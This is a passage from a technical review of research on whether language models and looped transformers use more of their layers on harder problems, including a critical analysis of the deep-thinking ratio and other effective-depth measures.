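Pretrained models have to handle every kind of text, and learning this task may have helped them little in training. Curth and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, training only on the answer word. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, here only to the attention steps. They also replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom. The table shows the results for models trained on stories of 2 to 10 hops.

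| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories of familiar length | Solved | Solved |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| When answers to harder stories become readable | At similar layers to easier ones | Later than easier ones |
| Layers that move information between tokens | About the same range as before training | Much more of the network |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (14.2 before) | 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

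In patching tests, both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers for longer chains, starting earlier and finishing later. With full fine-tuning, this difference was clearer, and information about the relations reached the last token in a clearer order, from the last relation to the first. These models also used more layers for relations such as "uncle" than for "brother", which usually leaves the answer unchanged. So their use of layers depended on how a relation changed the answer as well as on the number of relations.

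Much of this work took place before the final token. The fine-tuned models started combining relations while processing the story, before they could tell which two people the question would be about. The fully fine-tuned models did this even in their early layers, which in ordinary models mainly combine word pieces into words. Measuring only at the last token would miss this part of the computation.

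Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on longer stories because they already used all their depth on stories of up to 10 hops. This is plausible, but these models had also lost their general ability to predict text, so the failure could be part of wider damage. LoRA's success on longer stories may be partly due to shortcuts, because the family trees have only three generations and longer stories therefore need a higher proportion of siblings.

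LoRA didn't always preserve general ability either. Pythia 410M's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14.6 to 137.3, and Pythia 160M's rose from 23.5 to over 1,000. The largest Pythia model's perplexity rose only from 9.1 to 9.8.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. That model's depth score was flat across difficulty levels, but its logit-lens readouts showed answers to easier family stories forming in earlier layers. Csordás and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times the size of the largest model in the family-story study. Size may still matter among the smaller models, many of which could barely do the task.

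The studies define difficulty differently. MATH's levels reflect how hard a problem is for people. A level 5 problem may need a cleverer idea or a longer solution without requiring more computation for any one token. In MQuAKE, as in the family stories, difficulty is measured by the number of hops, but MQuAKE's questions also require knowledge about the world, so a two-hop question about an obscure politician may be harder for a model than a four-hop question about famous people. The family stories supply every fact, so they differ mainly in how many relations the model has to combine.

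Averaging over long answers could also hide an effect. If one token in 50 needs 10 more layers than usual, the average rises by only 0.2 of a layer. This is a reasonable objection to Hu and colleagues' finding that depth use doesn't change with difficulty, because they averaged over all the tokens in an answer. It applies less well to the depth score, which avoids this dilution by using maximum effects. However, one unusual token could produce a similar maximum at every difficulty level.

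Curth and colleagues provide the best evidence that the result depends on the measure. They applied some of the earlier studies' residual-stream measures to their own stories. In pretrained models, layer contributions were sometimes slightly larger for longer chains when averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token, where one would expect most of the relevant computation. Where the direction of the contributions differed, layers usually wrote newer content for the easier stories. In the fine-tuned models, however, layers clearly wrote newer content for the harder ones. These measures can therefore detect strong adaptation, but they did not detect the weaker pattern that the logit lens showed in some pretrained models.

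The two studies are therefore compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B, easy answers may settle a few layers sooner, while later tokens depend on the same layers whatever the difficulty. Neither result shows that a pretrained model regularly uses its last layers only for hard problems.

### Models that repeat their layers

In looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, researchers can change the number of repetitions, or loops, without retraining, and then see which tasks benefit.

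Looping a model's layers also adds depth without adding parameters. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a model that ran 12 layers twice and one with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on maths word problems (34.3 against 29.3), but its perplexity on ordinary text was worse (7.90 against 7.40). Repeating a computation can evidently help with some kinds of reasoning even when it makes a model worse at predicting text.

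Csordás and colleagues trained MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts transformer that reuses its layers, on arithmetic. In their four examples, it used more of its depth than a standard transformer did, and the depth it used seemed to depend more on the problem.

The training objective also affected how many layers the standard model used. It made little use of its second half when trained to predict both the questions and the answers, but used many more layers when trained to predict only the answers. The researchers suggest that predicting an arbitrary question takes up capacity that the model could use to solve it. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, training only on the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and the standard model's from 41% to 48%.

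*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a much larger looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its eight distinct layers are two at the start, a block of four that repeats, and two at the end. The number of loops varied randomly during training and averaged 32, which is equivalent to 132 layers. The trained model solved none of the GSM8K maths problems with one loop, but with 32 it solved 35% under strict marking and 42% when the marking allowed other answer formats.

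Easier tasks needed fewer loops. Le and colleagues report that Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag was 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more loops. (A table in the original Huginn paper gives HellaSwag accuracy as 48.7% at 16 loops, which would mean the largest gain came between 16 and 32 loops, but the paper also describes an early plateau.)

The number of useful loops also depended on the length of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Huginn's accuracy levelled off after about 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples. With one example, it levelled off at around 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, at around 32. The questions were no harder, so the extra loops seem to have helped the model use the examples.

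*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models trained to run their whole stack of layers up to four times. The table shows accuracy for the 1.4-billion-parameter models. The base version was tested on the simple science questions in ARC-Easy, and the "Thinking" version on the harder competition problems in OlympiadBench and AIME.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
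|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 59.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 82.1% | 66.8% | 38.0% |

After two loops, the base model had reached 96% of its four-loop score on ARC-Easy, while the Thinking model had reached 83% of its four-loop score on OlympiadBench and 54% on AIME. Part of this difference comes from the format of the tests, so it is not clear evidence that harder problems need more depth. ARC-Easy is multiple choice, so guessing earns some marks, while the competition problems require a long written solution, where a small error rate per token can ruin most answers. Extra loops could help just by making every token a little more reliable.

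Running more loops than the models were trained with generally made results worse. The larger Ouro-Thinking model's score on OlympiadBench fell from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight.

### Chains with a known number of steps

Tests with known numbers of steps avoid some of these problems. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test on a model that loops a GPT-2-style block. The model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 hops. With more loops, it solved some problems with more hops than it had seen in training, which is close to what the serial-step claim predicts. Every loop applied the same layers to the current vectors, so the extra loops added depth without adding knowledge.

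*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps in a problem from the number of times a model runs its layers. The two needn't match, because a single run, or loop, updates every position in the text at once. Training also ties the number of loops to the length of the input in some looped models. If such a model uses more loops on longer problems, that is a result of its design rather than a learned response to difficulty.

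*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines two-hop questions that Ouro gets wrong after the first loop and right after the third. For example, a question might ask for the colour of a person's box. The study compares the improvement on these questions with the improvement on the two matching one-hop questions, which ask which box belongs to the person and what colour that box is. This control is useful because later loops could appear to combine facts when they only make each fact easier to retrieve.

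The other study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), reports that Ouro takes more loops to reach a readable answer on harder tasks, though most of the refinement is over by the third loop. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third loop stays readable through all 16 loops tested, so later loops can preserve a result without adding another reasoning step.

### Which problems get the extra loops

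*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) studied whether a model uses more loops on harder problems, using arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations. The model had four layers, which could be looped up to six times. On expressions with more operations, its predictions stayed uncertain for more loops and its vectors took longer to stop changing. Since six loops were enough for 10 operations, the model can't have been using a separate loop for each operation.

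The number of loops needed also depended on how the researchers trained the model. During training, they had it make a prediction after every loop and varied how much each prediction counted. When early predictions counted most, the model reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops, using a rule that stopped it once it was confident. When every prediction counted equally, it needed 2.66 loops to reach 98% on the same kind of expressions, and never reached 99%. A late answer can therefore reflect how training weighted the predictions as well as how hard the problem is.

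Popescu and colleagues also trained models with a gate, a small component that learns when to stop looping. The gates assigned later exits to harder expressions. But one gated model got only 76.1% of answers right even when it ran all six loops, while a model trained without a gate got 100%. The gate influences how much each loop counts in training, so it can lead the model to learn a worse computation.

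Ouro also has a gate, which on ordinary text gives the four loops average exit probabilities of 3%, 14%, 34% and 49%, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. That is an average of about 3.3 loops per token. On MMLU, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports about 66% accuracy when the gate used an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 60% for two loops on every token and 67% for four. But exiting early may not save computation in practice. Le and colleagues note that Ouro's released code can return a prediction from an earlier loop but still runs all the remaining ones.

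The gate's average exit points aren't a reliable guide to difficulty. In Popescu and colleagues' tests of the smaller Ouro model, the gate stopped slightly earlier on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy (after 2.65 loops versus 2.72), even though accuracy was much lower on ARC-Challenge (59.8% versus 82.9%). But they chose the stopping threshold separately for each benchmark, so these averages partly reflect their settings.

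*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly. With two attempts per question, one version of Ouro solved 38% of a set of logic questions using one loop, 84% using two, 86% using three and 80% using four. The study then varied the number of loops by question, using Ouro's gate, a probe trained to predict how many loops a question needed, or random allocation. Each random allocation had the same mix of loop counts as the method it was compared with, so any advantage over it had to come from matching loop counts to questions.

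Neither method reliably beat chance. The probe never outperformed the best 5% of random allocations at any of the 19 computing budgets tested, on either of two Ouro models, and the gate did so once. With only 50 questions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also averaged the gate's output over the whole prompt, whereas Ouro normally makes a separate decision for each token, so the gate may still identify hard tokens within a question.

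## The deep-thinking ratio as a measure of effort

The best evidence for the effort claim comes from the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens in an answer whose predictions settle only in the last part of the network. Chen and colleagues found that answers with a higher ratio tend to be right more often, and they used the ratio to choose between answers after seeing only 50 tokens of each. The ratio seems to help predict whether an answer will be right, but it is much less clear that it measures effort, partly because it falls when the same model is set to reason for longer.

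### From readouts to a ratio

Each time the model generates a token, the method applies the logit lens to every layer. Let p(t, l) be the readout for token t at layer l, and p(t, L) the final prediction. The distance between them is

D(t, l) = JSD(p(t, L), p(t, l))

The method tracks the smallest distance so far, and the settling depth c(t) is the first layer where this running minimum is at or below a threshold g. For an answer of T tokens,

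deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ ρL) / T

Chen and colleagues use g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, a token therefore counts as deep if it settles at layer 31 or later.

The running minimum reaches g at the same layer as the distance itself, so c(t) records only the first crossing. Suppose two tokens have these distances in a 36-layer model, with no crossings of 0.5 between the layers shown except where the table implies one:

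| Layer | 12 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Token B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Token A counts as deep because its prediction first comes close to the final one after layer 32. Token B counts as shallow because its prediction comes close by layer 12, even though it then moves away and returns only at the very end. The paper describes deep-thinking tokens as ones whose predictions are significantly revised in deeper layers, which describes B better than A.

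### What counts as settled

A threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. Suppose the final layer is certain of one token, and a middle layer gives that token probability q. The distance is then

D = h((1 + q)/2) − ½h(q)

where h(x) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities x and 1 − x. In bits, D falls to 0.5 when q is about 0.29. The token has "settled" once a middle layer gives it a 29% chance, and the rise from 29% to 100% doesn't count as further thinking.

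The result also depends on the unit. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.20 midway through the network and 0.95 at the end, and the remaining probability is on different tokens in the two distributions. The average distribution gives the top token 0.575, so

D = ½[0.95 log(0.95/0.575) + 0.05 log 2] + ½[0.20 log(0.20/0.575) + 0.80 log 2]

With logarithms to base 2, this is about 0.62, so the token hasn't settled. With natural logarithms it is about 0.43, so it has.

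Chen and colleagues must have measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits or on an equivalent scale, because they also tested a threshold of 0.75 and report a positive trend there. In natural units, the divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, as *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) notes. Every token would then settle at the first layer, and every answer would have a ratio of zero. Someone who repeats the method with natural logarithms and g = 0.5 is using a threshold equivalent to 0.72 bits.

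The paper describes projecting the vector from each intermediate layer through the unembedding matrix, but it is unclear whether the model's final normalisation was applied first. Without it, the length of the vector would affect how sharp the readout is, because doubling the length doubles every gap between scores. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so some tokens might seem to settle late only because of that growth. Even with normalisation, the logit lens can fail to decode a prediction that an earlier layer already contains.

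The paper's explanation of ρ contradicts its formula. The paper says that lowering ρ narrows the deep region and so reduces the ratio. But under the formula, the deep region of a 36-layer model is layers 35 and 36 when ρ = 0.95 and layers 29 to 36 when ρ = 0.8, so lowering ρ can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged. The explanation is probably a slip, because the paper later calls 0.9 and 0.95 overly restrictive, which agrees with the formula.

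The slip may not affect the main results. In tests with GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relationship with accuracy stayed positive at all four values of ρ between 0.8 and 0.95. The threshold g mattered more, and the trend was noticeably flatter at g = 0.25. The paper recommends g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85 partly because they gave a high correlation with accuracy. This gives the ratio a small advantage over simpler scores that have no settings to tune.

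### The correlation with accuracy

The main experiment covered eight model variants from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, counting different reasoning levels of GPT-OSS as separate variants. There were four benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, HMMT 2025 (another maths competition) and GPQA-Diamond. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five bins by their score, and calculated the correlation between score and accuracy across the bins. They did the same for simpler scores. Averaged over the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the strongest correlations were:

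| Score | Mean correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (how far predictions are from giving every token equal probability) | 0.605 |
| Reversed length (shorter answers score higher) | 0.594 |

The other confidence scores had mean correlations as low as 0.219. The ratio was also the most consistent, with a negative correlation in only 2 of the 32 settings.

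The comparison with length matters most, because a long answer is often one in which the model got stuck. Chen and colleagues dismiss reversed length as an after-the-fact adjustment that doesn't represent effort. That is a fair objection to reversed length as a theory of thinking. But simply preferring shorter answers gives a correlation of 0.594, so the deep-thinking ratio's 0.687 is weaker evidence for a special role of late layers than it first appears.

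### What five bins do to a correlation

Averaging answers within bins removes most of the variation between individual answers, so it can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the five bins have evenly spaced scores and accuracies of 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. The correlation across the bins is exactly 1. If all the answers in a bin have the same score and the bins are equally large, the correlation between one answer's score and whether it is right is

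r = 0.02 × √2 / √(0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 0.06

where 0.02 is the rise in accuracy per bin and √2 is the standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 5.

A correlation between bins shows how closely they follow a straight line, but gives little information about how steep the line is. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates this with a different score, which counts "divergent" tokens by comparing a model with an auxiliary model. Accuracy fell from about 98% to between 24% and 29% as the number of divergent tokens rose, but only to between 45% and 54% as their share rose. The correlations between bin averages were still similar, at −0.985 and −0.937.

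Having only five bins is also a problem. With five independent points and no real relationship, a correlation at least as strong as 0.687, in either direction, would occur about one time in five. Positive correlations in 30 of 32 settings are much harder to explain by chance, although the settings share questions and model weights and so aren't independent tests. The results support a real association, but they don't show how reliable the ratio is for judging a single answer.

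A closely related score gives some idea of how large the difference can be. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, define a token's collapse depth as the first layer where the entropy of the logit-lens readout is at or below a threshold:

d(t) = first checked layer l with H(t, l) ≤ 0.25 nats

They check every fourth layer and set d(t) to the total number of layers, L, if none passes. An answer's score is the average of d(t)/L over its tokens. Settling depth measures agreement with the final prediction, but this score measures certainty, so a layer that is certain of the wrong token still counts as collapsed.

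Meng and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 500 maths problems. When they grouped the answers by collapse depth, accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the lowest group to 41% in the highest. But the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was only about 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. The rank correlation was about 0.15. They call the score near-chance for judging individual answers and attribute its statistical significance to the sample size of 8,000 answers. The deep-thinking ratio could do better, but we can't tell from its bin correlations.

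Differences between questions can also create a correlation. If hard questions lead to longer answers and more mistakes, length will predict errors even if it doesn't cause them. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's ordinary answers. The relationship fell to about zero among answers that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully the model wrote it out. We need to compare answers to the same question to see whether the deep-thinking ratio is useful beyond identifying easy questions.

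### Choosing answers after 50 tokens

Think@n makes such comparisons to choose which answers to finish. It starts n answers to a question, calculates the ratio on the first part of each, and drops the half with the lowest ratios. It then finishes the others and takes a majority vote. Chen and colleagues used 48 answers and calculated the ratio on the first 50 tokens of each. The table shows the accuracy of Think@n, of voting over all 48 answers, and of voting over the half with the highest self-certainty.

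| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Highest self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
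| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n was never worse than voting over all the answers, and it generated about half as many tokens. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and none of the competition gains in this table is larger than that. The paper also gives two figures for voting over all 48 answers on AIME 2025, 92.7% and 90.0%, so the gain there could be 2.0 or 4.7 points.

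Most of the saving comes from dropping half the answers, and dropping a random half would save about as much. The main comparison doesn't include a vote over a random half, which would probably do no better than a vote over all 48. The results therefore still suggest that the ratio helps, but they don't show by how much.

Think@n isn't just a way of picking short answers, which makes it better evidence for the ratio than the 32 correlations. On AIME 2025, the average GPT-OSS-120B answer had about 6,410 tokens. Subtracting the tokens in the dropped prefixes from Think@n's total leaves about 6,430 for each answer it kept. By the same calculation, kept answers in the other settings were within about 2% of the average length.

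If the ratio measures effort, it is harder to explain why such a short prefix works. On AIME 2025, Think@n scored 94.7% using the first 50 tokens and 94.0% using the whole answer. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation between trials with 50 tokens (1.6 points), so 50 tokens worked about as well as the whole answer. Prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens scored slightly lower than both, at 92.0% to 92.7%.

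But 50 tokens is less than 1% of a typical answer. In the paper's printed examples, the model spends its first 50 tokens restating the geometry problem and choosing coordinates. The two examples have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%, which in a 50-token prefix would be about 7 deep tokens for one and 9 or 10 for the other. The ranking can therefore depend on two or three tokens, all written before most of the reasoning.

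The signal could still be real, because a model's early vectors can contain information about whether it will succeed. For instance, they may encode that the problem is a familiar type. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's first reasoning step predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the full reasoning. The test had only 89 examples, and some of the signal may reflect which questions were hard. But if a good start explains Think@n's results, the ratio predicts success rather than measuring how much work the model went on to do.

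### The same ratio in other models

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied a version of the ratio to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 200 problems each from maths, code, logic and common sense. They kept the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 but changed the settling rule, so that a token settles only at the layer after which its distance stays below the threshold. Under this rule, token B in the earlier example would count as deep. They also state that they applied the final normalisation.

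Between 46% and 76% of all tokens counted as deep, and Yauw and colleagues conclude that the ratio selects too many tokens to be useful on its own. The new rule can only move a token's settling point to a later layer, so it explains some of the difference from the 13.9% and 19.0% in Chen and colleagues' examples. Different models and a different unit for the threshold might explain the rest.

The kinds of deep tokens also differed. In the three smaller models, most were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the", whereas function words often settled early in the GPT-OSS-120B example. Commas seem unlikely to require the most reasoning, though predicting one can involve a real choice about how the sentence continues.

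One of their results is more favourable. They looked for tokens whose final vectors were unusually informative about the correct answer. These tokens made up 1–3% of the output, and between 63% and 94% of them were also deep, depending on the model and area. But if about half to three-quarters of all tokens are deep, many of the informative ones will be deep by chance. The result suggests some connection between late settling and useful content, most clearly where the overlap was close to 90%. It doesn't test Chen and colleagues' main finding, that answers with a higher ratio are more often right.

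### Using depth to guide sampling

Meng and colleagues found a use for collapse depth despite its weakness on individual answers. Their method, depth-entropy guided sampling, favours an answer x in proportion to

p(x)⁴ × exp(5 D(x))

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer and D(x) is its average collapse depth as a share of the network. The method repeatedly rewrites an answer from a randomly chosen position. It always keeps the new version if this improves the balance of the formula and the chance of proposing each version, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.

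Depth does little more than break ties here. Suppose a model has 28 layers, and two answers differ only in that the tokens of one collapse 1.4 layers later on average. That answer's D(x) is 0.05 higher, which adds 0.25 to the logarithm of its score. A 6% increase in the answer's probability would have the same effect.

Even so, adding depth improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks in maths, coding and science. The median gain was about 4 points over the same kind of sampling based on probability alone. Meng and colleagues argue that a slight preference for better answers accumulates over many rewrites. The gains suggest that late-layer readouts contain information that the final probabilities miss, but depth could help choose between answers without measuring effort.

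They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in the trained version it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. They call this longer period of uncertainty a "deliberation phase". Training could instead have changed how the middle layers store their predictions, making those predictions harder to read with the logit lens.

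Another approach leaves out predictions altogether. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far the vector at each layer moves from one token to the next:

score = average over t of Σ w(t, l) ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

The weights w(t, l) are larger for layers that change the current token's vector more. In reasoning models, correct answers tended to have higher scores, and the difference was larger on maths than on subjects such as history and law. The number of tokens remained a competitive predictor of correctness. Furuya and Tanimura therefore compared answers of similar length from Qwen3-4B and found that their score still predicted which were correct. Applying the same check to the deep-thinking ratio would show how much of its correlation with accuracy comes from length.

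### Does a higher ratio mean more effort?

GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high reasoning levels, which the system prompt sets without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher levels but had a lower deep-thinking ratio, on both AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Within a single level, however, a higher ratio goes with better answers.

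They suggest that at higher levels the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision. This is plausible, but it means that the ratio measures at most the effort per token. The total can move the other way. In their printed example, the wrong answer has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, while the correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%:

0.139 × 27,724 ≈ 3,850 deep tokens

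0.190 × 3,725 ≈ 710 deep tokens

If each deep token represents a unit of hard thinking, the model did more than five times as much hard thinking on the answer it got wrong. The paper uses this pair to show that a concise answer can have a higher ratio, but the pair also shows why a high ratio doesn't imply a large amount of thinking.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of distance. The appendix repeats the analysis for GPT-OSS-120B at medium level with two other distances, keeping the other settings the same.

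| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the KL results to KL's asymmetry and numerical instability, and treat the comparison as a reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon. Part of the problem may be that a threshold of 0.5 means something different for each distance. If the final layer is certain of a token, KL in bits falls to 0.5 only when a middle layer gives that token a probability of 71%, compared with 29% for Jensen–Shannon. A fairer test would adjust the threshold for each distance. KL is still a reasonable way to measure late settling, and it gave a strong negative correlation with accuracy on one of the two benchmarks, so it is too general to say that late settling goes with accuracy.

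Chen and colleagues defend the ratio as "a proxy for measuring model computational effort" and warn that it may not be comparable across models or reasoning levels. Their summary for general readers is less cautious. It compares the layers to floors of a building and describes the model as making up its mind about easy words on the ground floor and revising difficult ones all the way to the top.

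Accuracy is the wrong test of whether the deep-thinking ratio measures effort. People usually put more effort into hard problems and still get more of them wrong, so a good measure of effort could easily correlate negatively with accuracy. A positive correlation could mean that more effort leads to more correct answers, or that the model writes differently when it is heading toward a correct answer. The family stories that Curth and colleagues used would allow a more direct test, because the number of relations to combine is known in advance. If the ratio measures effort, the model's prediction of the answer word should settle in later layers as that number rises, including among stories that the model gets right.

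## What a single depth score can support

Two ways of calculating how much of its depth a model uses can give answers as different as 7% and 86% for the same model on the same problems. A depth score can still be useful for comparing models or texts on the property it measures, but it can't show by itself that a model reasoned more, or more deeply.

The 7% and 86% come from Hu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether reasoning training or harder problems make a model use more of its layers. They compared 12 Qwen 2.5 models at four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size had a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a version of the base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a process called distillation. The test material was HellaSwag (everyday passages), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and AIME24 (competition maths). They defined effective depth in three ways:

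- The cosine measure averages the cosine similarity between the residual stream and what each layer, attention step and feed-forward step adds to it. Effective depth is the layer where this average turns from negative to positive, or roughly from erasing content to strengthening it.
- The KL measure takes the layer where the KL divergence between the logit-lens readout and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
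- The overlap measure takes the first layer where the overlap between the readout's top five tokens and the final top five exceeds 30%.

With layers numbered from 0, they converted each result to a share of the network:

ratio = (effective depth + 1) / number of layers

Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in their depth measures with reasoning training or difficulty. They suggest that reasoning models do better because they can reason over longer texts, not because each forward pass goes deeper. The table shows how often each measure went up or down in their results.

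| Measure | Distilled model compared with its base model (4 sizes × 3 datasets) | AIME24 compared with HellaSwag (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3 higher, 6 equal, 3 lower | 7 higher, 5 equal, 0 lower |
| KL | 4 higher, 2 equal, 6 lower | 6 higher, 3 equal, 3 lower |
| Overlap | 3 higher, 4 equal, 5 lower | 1 higher, 7 equal, 4 lower |

The results for reasoning training are mixed on every measure, as Hu and colleagues say. The results for difficulty depend more on the measure. The cosine measure rose from HellaSwag by one to four layers in seven models and fell in none, so someone using it alone might have concluded that harder problems use slightly more layers. But from GSM8K to AIME24, it rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five. The increase from HellaSwag may therefore reflect the difference between maths and everyday prose more than difficulty.

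### One model, three effective depths

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the three ratios are 0.75, 0.93 and 0.96. The model has 28 layers, so seven, two or one of them come after its effective depth, depending on the measure. Hu and colleagues conclude that language models fail to use their full depth, which is a natural reading of 0.75 but hard to reconcile with 0.96.

The KL and overlap measures differ most for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on GSM8K, where its ratio is 0.07 on the KL measure and 0.86 on the overlap measure. The model's KL ratio is 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24, so 0.07 is unlikely to mean that the model finishes its computation at the second layer.

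A threshold set at half the maximum can produce an outlier like this. Suppose the divergence is 20 nats at layer 0, stays at 9 nats from layer 1 to layer 21, and then falls. Half the maximum is 10, so the effective depth is layer 1. If the divergence at layer 0 were 17 nats instead, the threshold would be 8.5 and the effective depth would be layer 22 or later. A small change in the first readout, which is usually the least reliable, would move the score across most of the network.

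Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens, "exhibit some instability", and they call for better-validated ones. But even perfect measurements could point to different layers, because the cosine measure concerns the direction in which layers write, while the other two concern when a prediction becomes readable. These need not happen at the same layer.

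### How the mix of tokens changes a score

A score that averages over a whole answer also depends on which tokens the answer contains. Suppose that in some model, 10% of ordinary words and 60% of mathematical symbols settle late. An answer with 20% symbols then has a score of

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20

and an answer with 50% symbols has a score of

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35

The second score is 75% higher, although the model processed no token differently.

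Depth can differ greatly between kinds of token, as Gupta and colleagues found for determiners and nouns. Which kinds are deeper also varies. Tokens after mathematical operators settled late in Chen and colleagues' example, whereas most deep tokens in Yauw and colleagues' tests were spaces, punctuation and function words. Adding equations to an answer might therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

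The mix can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a third answer has 20% symbols, and that 15% of its words and 70% of its symbols settle late. Both figures are higher than in the answer with 50% symbols, but the third answer's score is only 0.26, compared with 0.35. Researchers could correct for this by calculating the late share r(k) for each kind of token k and combining the shares with fixed weights:

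standardised score = Σ w(k) r(k)

With weights of 65% for words and 35% for symbols, the third answer scores 0.34 and the other scores 0.28, so the third answer now ranks higher overall, as it does within each kind of token.

The same problem could affect Chen and colleagues' finding that the deep-thinking ratio falls at higher reasoning levels. The ratio would fall if longer reasoning contained a larger share of ordinary words that settle early.

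### Predicting an outcome without measuring effort

Psychologists distinguish between a test's predictive validity (how well its scores predict some outcome) and its construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Shoe size predicts children's reading ability because both increase with age, but it doesn't measure reading ability.

A depth score could predict correct answers without measuring how deeply a model reasons. Suppose a model writes more equations when it recognises a type of problem, and usually gets those problems right. If its predictions for symbols settle in late layers, those answers will also have a higher deep-thinking ratio. The ratio would then predict accuracy even if no token had taken more effort. Chen and colleagues' correlations with accuracy are evidence that the ratio predicts correct answers (predictive validity), but they leave open whether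 it measures reasoning depth (construct validity).

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested a different depth score against how long people take to read each word. Their score is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next. If s(i) is the surprisal in the readout after layer i, their resolution depth is

D = Σ v(i) |s(i) − s(i−1)| / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|

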